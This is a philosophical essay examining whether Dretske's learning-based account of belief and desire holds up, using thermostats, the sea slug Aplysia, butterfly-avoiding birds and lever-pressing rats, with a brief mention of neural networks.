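# Do Learned Internal States Amount to Beliefs and Desires?

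## Dretske's theory and the three charges against it

Beliefs and desires are the states people most often cite to explain what someone did. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and a desire is for an outcome that may or may not come about. Philosophers of mind have long asked what it takes for a physical system to have such states, and whether learning can produce them.

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an influential answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He held that an internal state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over behavior because of what it indicates about the surroundings. A desire, on his view, is what makes an outcome rewarding. Critics reply that this kind of learning produces only a trained link between a cue and a response. The dispute began with animals, because Dretske's main model was conditioning, in which rewards or repeated pairings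 of events change how an animal responds to a cue. It now extends to artificial neural networks, which also acquire internal states through training. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that even a program that labels photographs meets Dretske's conditions for behavior governed by thought.

### Explaining an action by belief and desire

*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) begins with Fred, who gets up from the living room and walks into the kitchen because he wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge. Such explanations rest on a principle that Bennett states in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, that a thinking system "does what it thinks will bring about what it wants." Strictly, then, Fred must also believe that going to the kitchen is a way to get the beer. This is a means-end belief, a belief that a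 certain action brings about a certain outcome, and people usually leave it out of the explanation because it is obvious.

The explanation presupposes that Fred's belief could serve other desires. If Fred were trying to give up drinking, the same belief might keep him out of the kitchen. Ludwig (1993) makes this point in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* with another example. A person who believes that a friend has insulted them may do nothing, return the insult, hit the friend, or start plotting the friend's downfall, depending on what else the person believes and wants. Someone who knew only about the belief could not predict which of these the person would do.

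Fred's desire could likewise combine with other beliefs. Had he thought the fridge was empty, he might have gone to the shop for a beer. His belief and desire can also enter into reasoning, including reasoning that leads to no movement. If Fred learns that the power has been off since morning, he can conclude that the beer is warm and decide to stay where he is.

Philosophers call this the belief-desire model of action. It is widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though many philosophers of action now think that intentions do something in planning that no combination of beliefs and desires can do. Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, accepts much of the model but faults it for overlooking pleasure and displeasure, which Carruthers thinks play a part in nearly all decisions. Both objections are that the model is incomplete, and they leave in place the assumption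 that causes trouble for Dretske, which is that beliefs and desires are separate states, each able to combine with others.

### From a bent strip to a belief

Fred's legs also moved because nerves fired and made his muscles contract. If neuroscience can eventually explain every movement of Fred's body, his belief about the beer seems to have nothing left to explain. A soprano's high notes can shatter a glass whatever the words mean, and Dretske did not want beliefs to move bodies that way, through the physical force of a brain state whose content made no difference. Bij de Weg's *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes him as writing that if beliefs and desires were not causally relevant to behavior, he would "fail to see why it would be worth having them." For Dretske, then, the content itself had to help explain Fred's walk to the kitchen.

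Dretske's solution was to distinguish two kinds of cause for the same behavior. He took behavior to be a process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M. The triggering cause is what set the process off on this occasion, while the structuring cause is why the system is arranged so that C causes M rather than some other movement.

Lockery and Stich explain the difference with a thermostat. On a warm day at a friend's house, the garage door suddenly opens. The rising temperature has bent a metal strip in the thermostat on the wall, and the bent strip has closed a circuit that powers the door motor. This explains what triggered the door, but no amount of further physical detail would explain why anyone connected a thermostat to it, which is what a visitor would most like to know. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in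 hot weather, or did it as a joke. Dretske claims that reasons, such as Fred's belief, explain why a system is wired as it is, while neuroscience alone explains what triggers the behavior, so the two explanations no longer compete.

To show how content could explain wiring, Dretske started from a relation called indication. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, defines C as indicating a condition F when C would not have occurred if F had not held. Ludwig states the relation in terms of probability, requiring that F have a probability of one given C and certain fixed background conditions. For example, the strip being bent (C) indicates that the house is hot (F). An indicator is an internal state that stands in this relation to some condition.

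The dependence only has to hold in normal surroundings. If children played with a hair dryer beside the thermostat every afternoon, a bent strip would not indicate that the house was hot. Indication is also common. If only the sun ever heats the house, the bent strip indicates both that the house is hot and that the sun has been shining.

Indication cannot be mistaken, however. If the house is cool, a bent strip does not indicate that it is hot. Beliefs can be false, so a belief has to be more than an indicator. Dretske therefore brought in functions, because a thing can fail to perform its function. When an electrician connects the strip to the motor because the strip bends in the heat, the strip acquires the function of indicating heat. If a hair dryer then heats the strip in a cool house, the strip misrepresents the house as hot. For Dretske, a representation is an indicator with the function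 of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* places such theories in a larger family that uses the biological notion of function, as in the function of a gland. As Stich points out, Dretske gave no analysis of function himself. This omission matters when one state indicates several things at once.

So far the strip owes its function to an electrician, who already had beliefs and desires. Dretske needed a connection that no such agent had set up, and he found it in learning. Suppose we change the example so that weak wires run to the door motor from the strip, a light sensor and a rain gauge. Now and then the door opens by chance. If the house then becomes more comfortable, a device strengthens the wires from whichever sensors were active; otherwise it weakens them. Opening the door makes the house more comfortable only when the house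 is hot. Over a summer of hot and cool, bright and dull days, the strip's wire therefore grows stronger than the others, until the strip opens the door by itself. C came to cause M because C indicates F, without anyone choosing the connection.

Dretske called this recruitment. In an animal, C is a state of the nervous system, M is a movement, and whatever makes some outcomes rewarding serves as the strengthening device. Once learning has recruited C, C has the function of indicating F, even though no one designed it to, and therefore represents F. C also guides what the animal does, which fits Dretske's description of beliefs, borrowed from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong, as "maps by means of which we steer." Stich describes the result as "a belief, or at least a proto-belief." Proto-belief is a convenient name for the recruited state while it remains open whether the state is a belief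 in the full sense.

Ludwig reports that Dretske identified a "pure desire" for an outcome with the tendency to form these links when the outcome follows a movement. This tendency can be called receptivity to reward, since the outcome serves as the reward.

Butlin condenses Dretske's account of belief into three conditions. Internal states of some type correlate with a feature of the environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when it is in those states, and this learning happens partly because of the correlation. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet these conditions because it hasn't learned anything. Neither does the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer, presumably through an internal state that tracks the season. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter so much, when evolution and design can also make such states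 control outputs. Butlin answers that without the learning requirement thermostats and plants would count as agents, but admits that this is not a satisfying reply.

One odd consequence of the requirement is that, if reasons are structuring causes, asking why Fred went to the kitchen is asking about his past. Ludwig objects that we would readily explain the actions of someone who had existed for only five minutes by citing that person's beliefs and desires. He also objects that C acquires its function only once it already causes M, so the function cannot have led C to cause M. C came to cause M because it had earlier indicated F. This second objection looks correct, and it means that Dretske explained the wiring by indication, the raw material of content, and not by content itself. It does less to undermine the claim that the recruited state is a belief, since that depends largely on what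 the state can do once it exists.

### Cues and responses without beliefs and desires

If the learning house acquired a few more links, so that cold turned on the furnace and rain closed the skylight, it would have an indicator-response mapping, which is a set of learned links from cues to responses with no separate states for how things are and what the system wants. The house might handle the weather very well, but the information that it is hot would exist there only as a tendency to open the garage door. Fred's belief about the beer, by contrast, doesn't lead to any particular action until it combines with a desire, and he can lose the desire and keep the belief.

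Papineau, in *Human Minds*, uses a hypothetical animal to show the limits of such links. The animal has learned through conditioning to shake apple trees when it is hungry and to throw apples at predators when it is threatened. If a predator appears when there are no apples on the ground, it would make sense for the animal to shake a tree to get some. Its two learned dispositions will not by themselves produce this, because hunger triggers the shaking and a predator does not. The animal does have drives, which switch its links on and off, so sensitivity to its own needs is not enough to get it beyond a mapping.

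Papineau still counts these links as rudimentary representations of causal facts, such as the fact that shaking trees produces apples. He also points out that animals associate one cue with another, as when a bell comes to stand for food, and that these associations can combine with learned responses to produce behavior the animal has never tried before. So even simple mechanisms allow some combining, but the dispositions in the apple case lack a way to chain one means to another.

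Bennett's test for whether to attribute beliefs and desires is whether a single mechanical rule would do instead. A thermostat set to keep a room near 68 degrees closes its switch at 66 and opens it at 70. Since that rule covers everything the thermostat does, Bennett concludes that it is false, and not just unnecessary, to say it wants the room warmer. But if an animal gets its food by running, digging, climbing and keeping still, in response to many different sights and smells, no single rule from sensation to movement covers all its behavior. The generalization that the animal does what it thinks will get it food does cover it. This test is more lenient than Dretske's critics would like, because an animal with enough separate links between sensation and movement, all of them ways of getting food, might pass it even if none of its states could ever serve a new purpose.

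### What the critics say is missing

Lockery and Stich charge that recruitment produces, at most, proto-beliefs. Human beliefs can be very specific. Fred, for example, believes that there is a bottle of beer in the fridge, not a bottle of ale or stout. Lockery and Stich doubt that a state that gets its content from indication could be so specific.

A separate difficulty is that receptivity to reward seems too minimal to count as desire. It explains how an animal came to be trained. But wanting a beer, as people ordinarily understand it, is a state Fred is in now, and it can lead him to do something that has never brought him a beer before.

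The broadest charge, which applies to both belief and desire, is that neither a proto-belief nor receptivity to reward has the right inferential role, meaning the ways a state combines with other states to yield new conclusions and decisions. Nor do they allow recombination, the ability to form new thoughts from the parts of existing ones. Anyone who can think that the beer is in the fridge and the milk is on the table can also think that the milk is in the fridge. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could ever give a state effects that vary, as a belief's do, with everything else the believer thinks and wants. *Toward a naturalistic theory of rational intentionality* asks how far accounts like Dretske's can be built up to cover the full rational powers of a mature human being.

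According to Lockery and Stich, Dretske thought the proto-beliefs of a rat or a sea slug are much the same sort of thing as his own belief that there is a beer left in the fridge. The main difference, on this view, is that people have more of these states, in richer networks.

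## A conditioned sea slug and a bird that avoids monarch butterflies

Dretske's comparison between a sea slug's states and his own belief about the beer is unusually easy to examine because neuroscientists know a good deal about how sea slugs learn. The marine mollusk *Aplysia* has a nervous system simple enough for researchers to trace a reflex from cell to cell. If learning can turn an indicator into a belief, they should be able to identify where this happens in *Aplysia*.

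The question of exactly what a recruited state represents is easy to confuse with the question of whether it is a belief, which depends on what the state does in the animal. A fuel gauge represents the amount of fuel in a tank quite precisely but has no beliefs. An imprecise representation can still be a belief. People who have never learned to tell frogs from toads have beliefs about the animals in their pond, even if nobody could say whether these beliefs are about frogs or about frogs and toads.

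### One strengthened connection

*Aplysia* has a fleshy spout, called the siphon, near its gill. When something touches the siphon, the slug draws its gill into a cavity on its back. Sensory neurons from the siphon produce much of this movement by acting directly on the motor neurons that pull in the gill. There are more than twenty of these sensory neurons, and Lockery and Stich treat each as an indicator of touch to a particular region of the siphon. A shock to the tail makes the slug withdraw its gill much more strongly.

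In experiments published in 1983, two groups of researchers paired the tail shock with activity in one siphon sensory neuron but not in another. Afterwards the gill responded more strongly to the paired neuron but not to the other. Later studies traced the change to the synapse, where the sensory neuron meets the motor neuron. Another neuron, which responds to tail shock, strengthens the synapse when the shock is paired with activity in the sensory neuron.

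This is classical conditioning, in which the reinforcer comes with a cue whatever the animal does. Dretske's model was operant conditioning, in which the reinforcer depends on the animal's action, as when a rat gets food for pressing a lever. Lockery and Stich argue that his account fits both. In each case, many indicators could come to control a movement, and the one that does is the one that indicates the condition that goes with reinforcement. It also doesn't matter that the slug's connections exist before training, like the weak wires in the learning house. Dretske only needs what the neuron indicates to explain why its connection grew stronger and its neighbor's did not.

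The slug therefore seems to meet the three conditions in Butlin's condensed version of Dretske's account. The neuron's firing correlates with touch, the slug learns to withdraw more strongly when the neuron fires, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. The slug meets the last condition only on a slightly generous reading, because the experimenters paired the shock with the neuron's activity, and the synapse would presumably have grown stronger whatever had made the neuron fire. Outside the laboratory, though, touch makes the neuron fire. If touches to one part of a slug's siphon regularly come just before something hurts it, the slug will learn to withdraw harder because the firing indicates touch.

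It is less clear what we gain by calling this state a belief. Lockery and Stich point out that a wiring diagram can show how a cue leads to a movement, but can't explain why one animal responds to the cue when its identical twin does not. To explain that, we need the animal's history, including what its internal states indicated while it was learning. Lockery and Stich call such explanations "quasi-intentional." But the history seems to be enough by itself. Someone who knows that touches in one place came with shocks, and that a certain neuron fires at those touches, already knows why the slug withdraws so hard. Adding that the slug believes something is touching it doesn't help predict what it will do.

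Calling the state a belief also makes a strange distinction between neighboring neurons. Before training, two neighboring neurons both fire when the slug is touched and help pull in the gill. After training, one of them does so more strongly. Dretske's account seems to make that neuron's activity a proto-belief while the other's remains part of a reflex, although the two do the same job.

### Relay or representation

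Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, turns this kind of doubt into a general objection. He criticizes what he calls the receptor notion of representation, common in neuroscience and neural network research, on which an internal state represents a condition because it reliably responds to that condition. Ramsey argues that anyone who posits representations must explain how a physical state serves as one in the system that contains it, which a theory of the state's content doesn't do. He considers Dretske's work perhaps the clearest and most sophisticated defense of the receptor notion, but still finds the notion "too weak to have any real explanatory value." In his view, many of the states that researchers call representations are better described as relays, which pass the effect of a stimulus on to something else.

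*Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of Ramsey's book, explains why this dispute is about more than terminology. If every internal state that responds to particular inputs counted as a representation, almost any mechanism that could produce behavior would contain representations. That minds represent the world would no longer be an interesting claim that might turn out false.

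The slug's neuron fits the description of a relay well. Touch makes it fire, and its firing moves the gill. Dretske could answer that this relay, unlike an ordinary reflex, has acquired a function through learning. But learning explains how the neuron came to have its present influence on the gill, without giving the neuron anything new to do.

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, defends Dretske's framework. He objects that Ramsey's reasoning proves too much if it disqualifies a state merely because its content depends on a relation found throughout nature. DNA transcription depends on electrostatic forces, which also act everywhere, but that gives biologists no reason to stop talking about nucleic acids. For Rupert, the significance of a common ingredient depends on how it works within a larger system. He counts a state as a mental representation only if it belongs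 to a cognitive architecture, an organized set of parts whose interactions explain intelligent behavior. The state must also help guide that behavior by tracking what the behavior concerns, and its role must depend on distinctively cognitive processing, such as a learning procedure that corrects errors.

Rupert's best example is a type of cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges at a particular angle. Such a cell is a detector, but it isn't tied to any single behavior. A person who can see edges can see a table, and can then put a coffee cup on it or push it against the door to keep out intruders.

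This is a good defense of the edge detector, but it does little for the touch neuron, whose known contribution is to one movement. Rupert dismisses one of Ramsey's own examples, a car with sensors around its edge, because the car doesn't display a wide variety of intelligent behavior. The gill reflex seems to fail for the same reason. *Aplysia* as a whole may do better. Lockery and Stich note that *Aplysia* or its close relatives show blocking, for example, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if a cue it already knows predicts the same outcome. That is more sophisticated than strengthening whatever is active, but the learning is still a change in which cues control which movements.

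Another way to save the receptor notion is to restrict it. *Representation Re-construed* proposes that we ascribe natural representations only to systems we regard as organisms. That would exclude the thermostat and include the slug, but for a reason unrelated to what the touch neuron does. It might also include plants, since, as Morgan observes, they have receptor states too. Ward (2026) instead sets a condition on the state itself, holding that a state that directs behavior represents an action or goal only if it can be separated from particular behaviors. The touch neuron's firing doesn't meet this condition in the circuit that Lockery and Stich describe.

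### Half description, half instruction

There may be something between a relay and a belief. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) begins with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a grocery list that can either direct a shopper or describe what the shopper has bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag in the first case and in the list in the second. Millikan proposes that some simple representations direct and describe at once, and names them after the pushmi-pullyu, the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end.

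Millikan's main example is a hen's food call. The call brings the chicks to the hen so that they can eat, and it works properly only if there is food where she is. It therefore means something like "here's food now" and also "come here now and eat." Millikan assumes that the chicks go when they hear the call, without first forming a belief about where the food is, calling up a desire to eat, and inferring that they should go there.

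A honeybee's dance likewise describes where nectar is and directs other bees to fly there. There is evidence that the dance causes a bee that follows it to mark the place on an inner map, which sounds much more like forming a belief. But Millikan argues that an internal map is not enough for belief if the animal can use it in only one way. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the place and collect the nectar, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu state.

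The touch neuron's activity could also have this double content, describing a touch and directing the gill to withdraw. It would then be a modest kind of representation, contrary to Ramsey, but not a belief. A representation that only describes is no use to an animal until it is combined with a goal. Millikan concludes that an animal with separate beliefs and desires must already be capable of practical inference, which is working out what to do from what is the case and what the animal wants. She expects separate beliefs and desires to have evolved later than pushmi-pullyu states, which require no inference. An indicator-response mapping could consist entirely of pushmi-pullyu states.

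Human thought may also contain pushmi-pullyu states. Millikan suggests that an intention both directs a person's action and describes what they will do, which lets them make other plans around it. So a state can both direct and describe and still take part in reasoning. The slug's state falls short of a belief or desire because its only effect is to withdraw the gill.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, raises a problem for Millikan's classification. Her theory of content is teleosemantic, meaning it explains content by biological function. Artiga argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, the core principles of teleosemantic theories imply that all representations are. Fred's belief about the beer would then be a pushmi-pullyu state too, and the label would no longer distinguish his belief from the slug's state. But Fred and the slug would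 still use their states differently, since Fred's belief can go unused until he wants a beer.

### Which butterflies?

Dretske's example of a bird that learns to avoid monarch butterflies raises the question of what a recruited state represents. Monarchs store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats one quickly learns to avoid them. In the example, viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but taste fine, so the bird avoids them too. (Biologists have since found that real viceroys can also taste bad, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) Lockery and Stich imagine a bird that has eaten several noxious monarchs, a viceroy or two, and one monarch that had stored none of the substance. The bird now has an internal state, C, that makes it avoid any butterfly that looks like a monarch.

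Dretske's rule is that if C came to control the movement because it indicated a certain condition, C represents that condition. Only noxious monarchs punished the bird, so C should represent noxious monarchs. An advantage of this answer is that the bird can make mistakes, since it would be wrong about every viceroy it avoided. But Lockery and Stich argue that the rule gives the wrong result for animals that are rewarded only some of the time. Suppose pressing a lever brings a rat food only when a light is on, and not always then. By Dretske's rule, the rat's internal state represents only the flashes of light during which pressing brings food. Yet the rat also presses during the other flashes, because it can't tell them apart, so Lockery and Stich say it has surely learned about the light.

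Millikan's account of function offers a partial answer, because it allows a mechanism to fail more often than it succeeds and still have its function. The blink reflex has the function of keeping things out of the eye, even if most blinks keep nothing out. C could likewise have the function of indicating noxious monarchs even if most of the butterflies that triggered it were harmless. But it seems harsh to say that the bird has a false belief each time a harmless one triggers C. Avoiding all of them is a sensible policy when some taste foul, and a person who followed it would think only that this butterfly *might* be noxious. Nothing in the bird's training determines whether C means that the butterfly is noxious or only that it might be.

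It is hard to find anything in the bird that supports the idea that C represents monarchs, noxious or not, although most people would describe what the bird has learned that way. The harmless monarch did no more than the viceroys to teach the bird to avoid butterflies, and the bird can't see any difference between monarchs and viceroys.

The remaining option is that C represents monarchs and viceroys alike. This fits the bird's behavior, but it means the bird is right whenever it avoids a viceroy. As Lockery and Stich point out, there is then no obvious limit to what C represents. If a painted paper butterfly also triggered C, we would have to say that C represented monarchs, viceroys and painted paper butterflies. A state that represents whatever triggers it can never be mistaken, and Dretske added functions to indication to allow for mistakes.

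Lockery and Stich treat indication here as a strong correlation, which makes the problem look slightly easier than it is. Where monarchs and viceroys both live, both trigger C. On the strict definition of indication, which allows no exceptions, C therefore indicates only that one or the other is present, not that a monarch is, let alone a noxious one. If C had the function of indicating monarchs, its function would be to indicate something it had never indicated in the strict sense.

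The same difficulty arises without mimicry. Stich describes a dog, Fido, whose owner, Clyde, beats him when drunk. Clyde also fumbles with the door lock when he is drunk, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. The state that sends Fido to the basement indicates a certain sound, but it also indicates that Clyde is fumbling with the lock, that he is drunk, that he is in a nasty mood, and that Fido will get a beating unless he hides. Stich can't say which of these the state has the function of indicating. We could ask the same question about the slug, whose neuron might represent a touch or a coming shock.

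Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, sets out Dretske's answer to one version of this problem. If an animal can detect the same condition in several ways, no one cue is necessary for its behavior, so its internal state must have the function of indicating the condition that the cues have in common. If Fido also learned to hide when he smelled whiskey, his state would represent Clyde's drunkenness rather than the sound of the lock. Someone might reply that it represents "fumbling or whiskey." Dretske responded that an animal can keep learning new cues, so this list would keep changing, whereas a representation should keep the same content. This answer may work for Fido, although it doesn't settle whether his state is about Clyde's drunkenness or his nasty mood. It doesn't work for the bird, because monarchs and viceroys give the bird the same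 cue.

### Viceroys thinning out across a state

Stich also argues that it can be indeterminate what C indicates, even before any question about functions arises. He imagines a species of bird that lives across a state with many monarchs and viceroys at one end, only monarchs at the other, and gradually fewer viceroys in between. C indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but it indicates monarchs or viceroys where there are many viceroys. Stich sees no principled way to say where the change occurs. If a bird in the middle avoids a very rare viceroy, the bird may have mistaken it for a monarch, or may have correctly recognized it as a monarch or viceroy.

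According to Richardson, Dretske replied in his "Reply to Reviewers" (1990) that the only principled standard is perfect reliability. By that standard, a bird has a monarch indicator only when it is at the far end of the state, where it has no chance of mistaking a viceroy for a monarch. Richardson objects that a strong wind could always blow a viceroy there. If Dretske meant only that the chance must be small enough to neglect, Stich can ask how small it must be. Dretske admitted he had no principled answer, but thought the same problem "bedevils many areas of philosophy."

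This reply is better than it sounds. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Similarly, the content of C may be clear at either end of a range of cases even if it is unclear in the middle, so borderline cases don't show that the bird lacks a belief.

The strict standard even allows some mistakes. A bird that learned at the monarch-only end of the state and then flew to the other end would mistake the first viceroy it saw for a monarch. But a bird that had learned among viceroys would be right about the same butterfly, even if the two birds had identical brains and behaved identically. Whether a bird was in error would then depend on where it had learned. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation, and this seems right for birds that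 learn among viceroys.

### Repairing the notion of function

Rupert avoids part of the problem by looking at individual occasions of learning. Suppose an internal state occurs when a farmer sees a cow and, occasionally, when the farmer mistakes a horse for a cow. The state then indicates only that there is a cow or a horse. But if fetching a milking stool succeeds only when a cow is there, learning can give the state the function of indicating cows, so the farmer can be wrong about a horse. By the same reasoning, the bird's state again has the function of indicating noxious monarchs, and the difficulty about occasional rewards returns.

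Rupert also argues against broad contents such as "monarch or viceroy." Suppose a woman has an internal state associated with her acquaintance John, which leads her to greet him by name and to give him something he had asked to borrow. One day she says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom. Rupert compares saying that her state represents "John or Tom" to overfitting in statistics, in which a model matches the existing data so closely that it predicts new data badly. The hypothesis that the state represents John will better predict what she does next.

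This works well for the woman because her state affects many of her dealings with John that have nothing to do with Tom. All the bird does with these butterflies is avoid them, and it avoids viceroys as reliably as monarchs. "Monarch or viceroy" therefore predicts the bird's behavior at least as well as "monarch" does. The narrower content would be justified only if the bird did something with monarchs that it didn't do with viceroys. Imprecise content doesn't show that there is no belief, but a state's content may be imprecise because the state has only one use.

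The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle argued that Dretske's implicit understanding of function doesn't fit the data from operant conditioning, and proposed to base the notion on the changes that learning makes in the brain. On her view, explaining a piece of behavior takes only two sets of facts: the conditions in the world that go with activity in a neural circuit, and the movement that results. The animal's goals help pick out the relevant conditions. This notion of function is more definite than the intuitive one that Stich found unhelpful, and neuroscientists can investigate it. But apart from the goals, it includes nothing that an indicator-response mapping lacks, so it may save Dretske's explanation of behavior without showing that the states in it are beliefs.

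In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) also judges that Dretske failed to explain representation by combining correlation and function, though he thinks parts of the failure point toward a better theory.

### Oedipus and the morning star

Human beliefs can differ even when they concern the same facts. Oedipus thought that Jocasta would make him a good wife but not that his mother would, although Jocasta was his mother. Lockery and Stich add that someone can believe one of two logically equivalent statements without believing the other, if the equivalence isn't obvious. People also have beliefs about things they can't reliably identify. Fred may believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without knowing how to tell a diamond from a fake.

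Indication alone can't produce distinctions like these. Any state of Oedipus that indicated that Jocasta was in the room would also indicate that his mother was in the room. Lockery and Stich conclude, convincingly, that Dretske's proto-beliefs are poor models for human beliefs. But the bird may still have beliefs. English has separate words for monarchs and viceroys, and the bird may have a belief that neither word expresses. Lockery and Stich leave it to future research whether belief plays any part in explaining what animals do.

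Rupert adapts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's explanation of how human beliefs come to differ so finely. A man called Alex thinks that Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are two different things, although both are the planet Venus. When a friend invites him to look at Hesperus at five in the morning, he says that it isn't out then, but that he would love to see Phosphorus. On Rupert's explanation, Alex has two internal symbols for the same planet, one linked to his other thoughts about the evening sky and the other to his thoughts about the morning sky.

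If this is right, some of the precision that Lockery and Stich find lacking in the bird comes from connections among a person's internal states, and a closer correlation with the world would not supply it. Oedipus could have had two symbols for Jocasta in the same way. To be more like a human belief, C would need connections to other states that let the bird use what it had learned for something besides avoiding butterflies. If a bird had learned only not to eat monarchs, and then lured a rival to a bush full of them, we would have a much better reason to say that it believed something about them.

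## A rat that presses a lever for food

A bird that lured a rival to a bush full of monarchs would need both a belief about butterflies and a desire, such as to be rid of the rival. Dretske gave his account of desire in chapter 5 of *Explaining Behavior*. The account is easiest to understand through an animal earning a reward, and the usual example is a rat in a box with a light, a lever and a food dispenser.

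### What the rat believes and what it wants

At the start of training, the light sometimes goes on, and various states of the rat's nervous system indicate that it is on, but none of them makes the rat press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press while the light is on, and a pellet drops. Lockery and Stich point out that the pellet depends on both the light and the press. An indicator of the light so gradually comes to control the pressing, as the bent strip came to control the garage door.

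This indicator serves as the belief. It represents only that the light is on, and nothing about levers or food. Training linked the indicator to the movement because pressing brings food, but no separate state represents that fact.

The rat's receptivity to reward serves as the desire. If a hungry rat gets a pellet after pressing the lever, it becomes more likely to press again, while a drop of water would have much less effect. The reverse would be true of a thirsty rat. The hungry rat's "pure desire", in Dretske's term, is for food, not water or lever-pressing, because hunger makes the rat receptive to food as an outcome.

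Desires therefore get their content differently from beliefs. The indicator represents the light because it correlates with the light, but hunger does not correlate with food and, if anything, correlates with a lack of it. This difference is an advantage of Dretske's account, because people and animals often want what they don't have.

The content of the desire also helps explain how the rat came to be wired as it is, because the same training would have changed nothing if the rat had not been receptive to food. So belief and desire work together in the rat, as they do in Fred, but in the rat they do so during training. Once the link exists, the light activates the indicator, which moves the paw. Learning might also recruit hunger, since the rat was hungry whenever pressing produced food. The rat would then press only when it was hungry and the light was on. But hunger would be acting as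 a switch, and Papineau's apple-shaking animal has switches of that kind even though it has only learned links.

### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

People want many things only because of what they believe. Fred wants to go to the kitchen because he believes the beer is there. If he learned that it was in the garage, he would no longer want to go to the kitchen. Philosophers call such desires instrumental, and they call a desire for something for its own sake intrinsic. Dretske's pure desires are basic, and he needed to explain how they give rise to desires that depend on belief.

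The usual explanation is that people form instrumental desires by reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), this is relatively uncontroversial, at least among philosophers who expect science to find the causes of desires. Someone who wants one thing and believes that a second would make it more likely comes to want the second too. The new desire is stronger the more the person wants the first thing and the more useful the second appears for getting it.

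To want to press the lever as a means to food, the rat would have to believe that pressing brings food. Its training has not produced this means-end belief, so the rat could press the lever thousands of times without having an instrumental desire to press it.

This gap matters most when an animal or person does something new. Fred can want to knock on a neighbor's door because he thinks the neighbor has beer, even if knocking on doors has never gotten him beer. Andrew Melnyk complained that Dretske's theory could not be extended to new behavior. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) admitted that he had not extended it but denied that this was impossible, and said that chapter 6 of his book was about this problem. An extended theory would need to explain how means-end beliefs arise, as well as how one indicator gains control of one movement.

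Conditioning produces something that resembles an instrumental desire. If the dispenser always clicks before a pellet drops, the click can become rewarding too, and the rat may learn to do things that make the dispenser click. But the rat can find the click rewarding without believing that clicks lead to food. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) warns against equating such learned cues with instrumental desires.

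### Desire as a disposition to act

Dretske's account competes with a simpler one, the action-based theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most widely held theory of desire. On this theory, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A woman who wants a mango is disposed to look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. Without the reference to belief, a person who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter.

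By this standard, the trained rat hardly wants food. It presses the lever, but nothing in its training suggests that it would do whatever else it believed would bring food.

Still, a disposition to act doesn't seem to be enough for desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, and it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios to be on. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The thought may make him nervous enough to serve that way, although he doesn't want to double-fault. Millikan and Papineau can deal with the tennis player by defining a desire as a state whose *function* is to produce actions, because making him double-fault is not the function of his belief.

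Stampe also contributed a paper, "Desires as Reasons," to a 1990 symposium on *Explaining Behavior*. Ludwig says that when we explain an action by giving reasons, we do two things: we identify what caused the action, and we show what there was to be said for it from the agent's point of view. He cites Stampe's paper for the doubt that Dretske's account provides adequately for the second.

This doubt applies to the rat. The pellets it received for pressing the lever explain why it presses, but a mild electric current to the right part of its brain might have trained it just as well. In either case, we would know what strengthened the pressing but not whether the rat saw any reason to press.

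On Stampe's own theory (1987), to want something is for it to appear good to you, so a desire shows what the agent saw in the action. But this may require too much of a rat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rats seem to want to get away from cats but don't seem to represent anything as good. Dretske's account has the opposite problem, because it requires so little for a desire that we learn little from it about the animal's point of view.

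### Frog legs, pi and a party

People can want things that have never rewarded them. A theory based on reward can allow for this, because receptivity comes before the first reward. An untrained rat is already in a condition in which food would strengthen its behavior. But the theory implies that people have too many desires of this kind. Pober describes Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party to please her host, and loves them. If a desire is just a readiness to find something rewarding, Marge wanted frog legs even when the thought of them disgusted her.

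A defender of the theory could say that Marge had always wanted food that tastes like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober accepts that she may have had this desire, but not that we would ordinarily say she had it. Disappointment is also a problem for the theory. Someone may long for years to live by the sea and then hate it there. It would be strange to conclude that they had never wanted to live there.

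Other desires are for things that no action could bring about. A person might want pi to be a rational number, wish never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in their favor regardless of what they do. Philosophers usually raise these cases against action-based theories, whose defenders can reply that these are wishes, not desires. The cases are at least as much of a problem for Dretske, who defined a pure desire in terms of an outcome reinforcing the movement it follows. The committee's decision might reinforce something the person happened to be doing at the time, such as wearing lucky socks. But pi is not rational, so its being rational will never reinforce anything.

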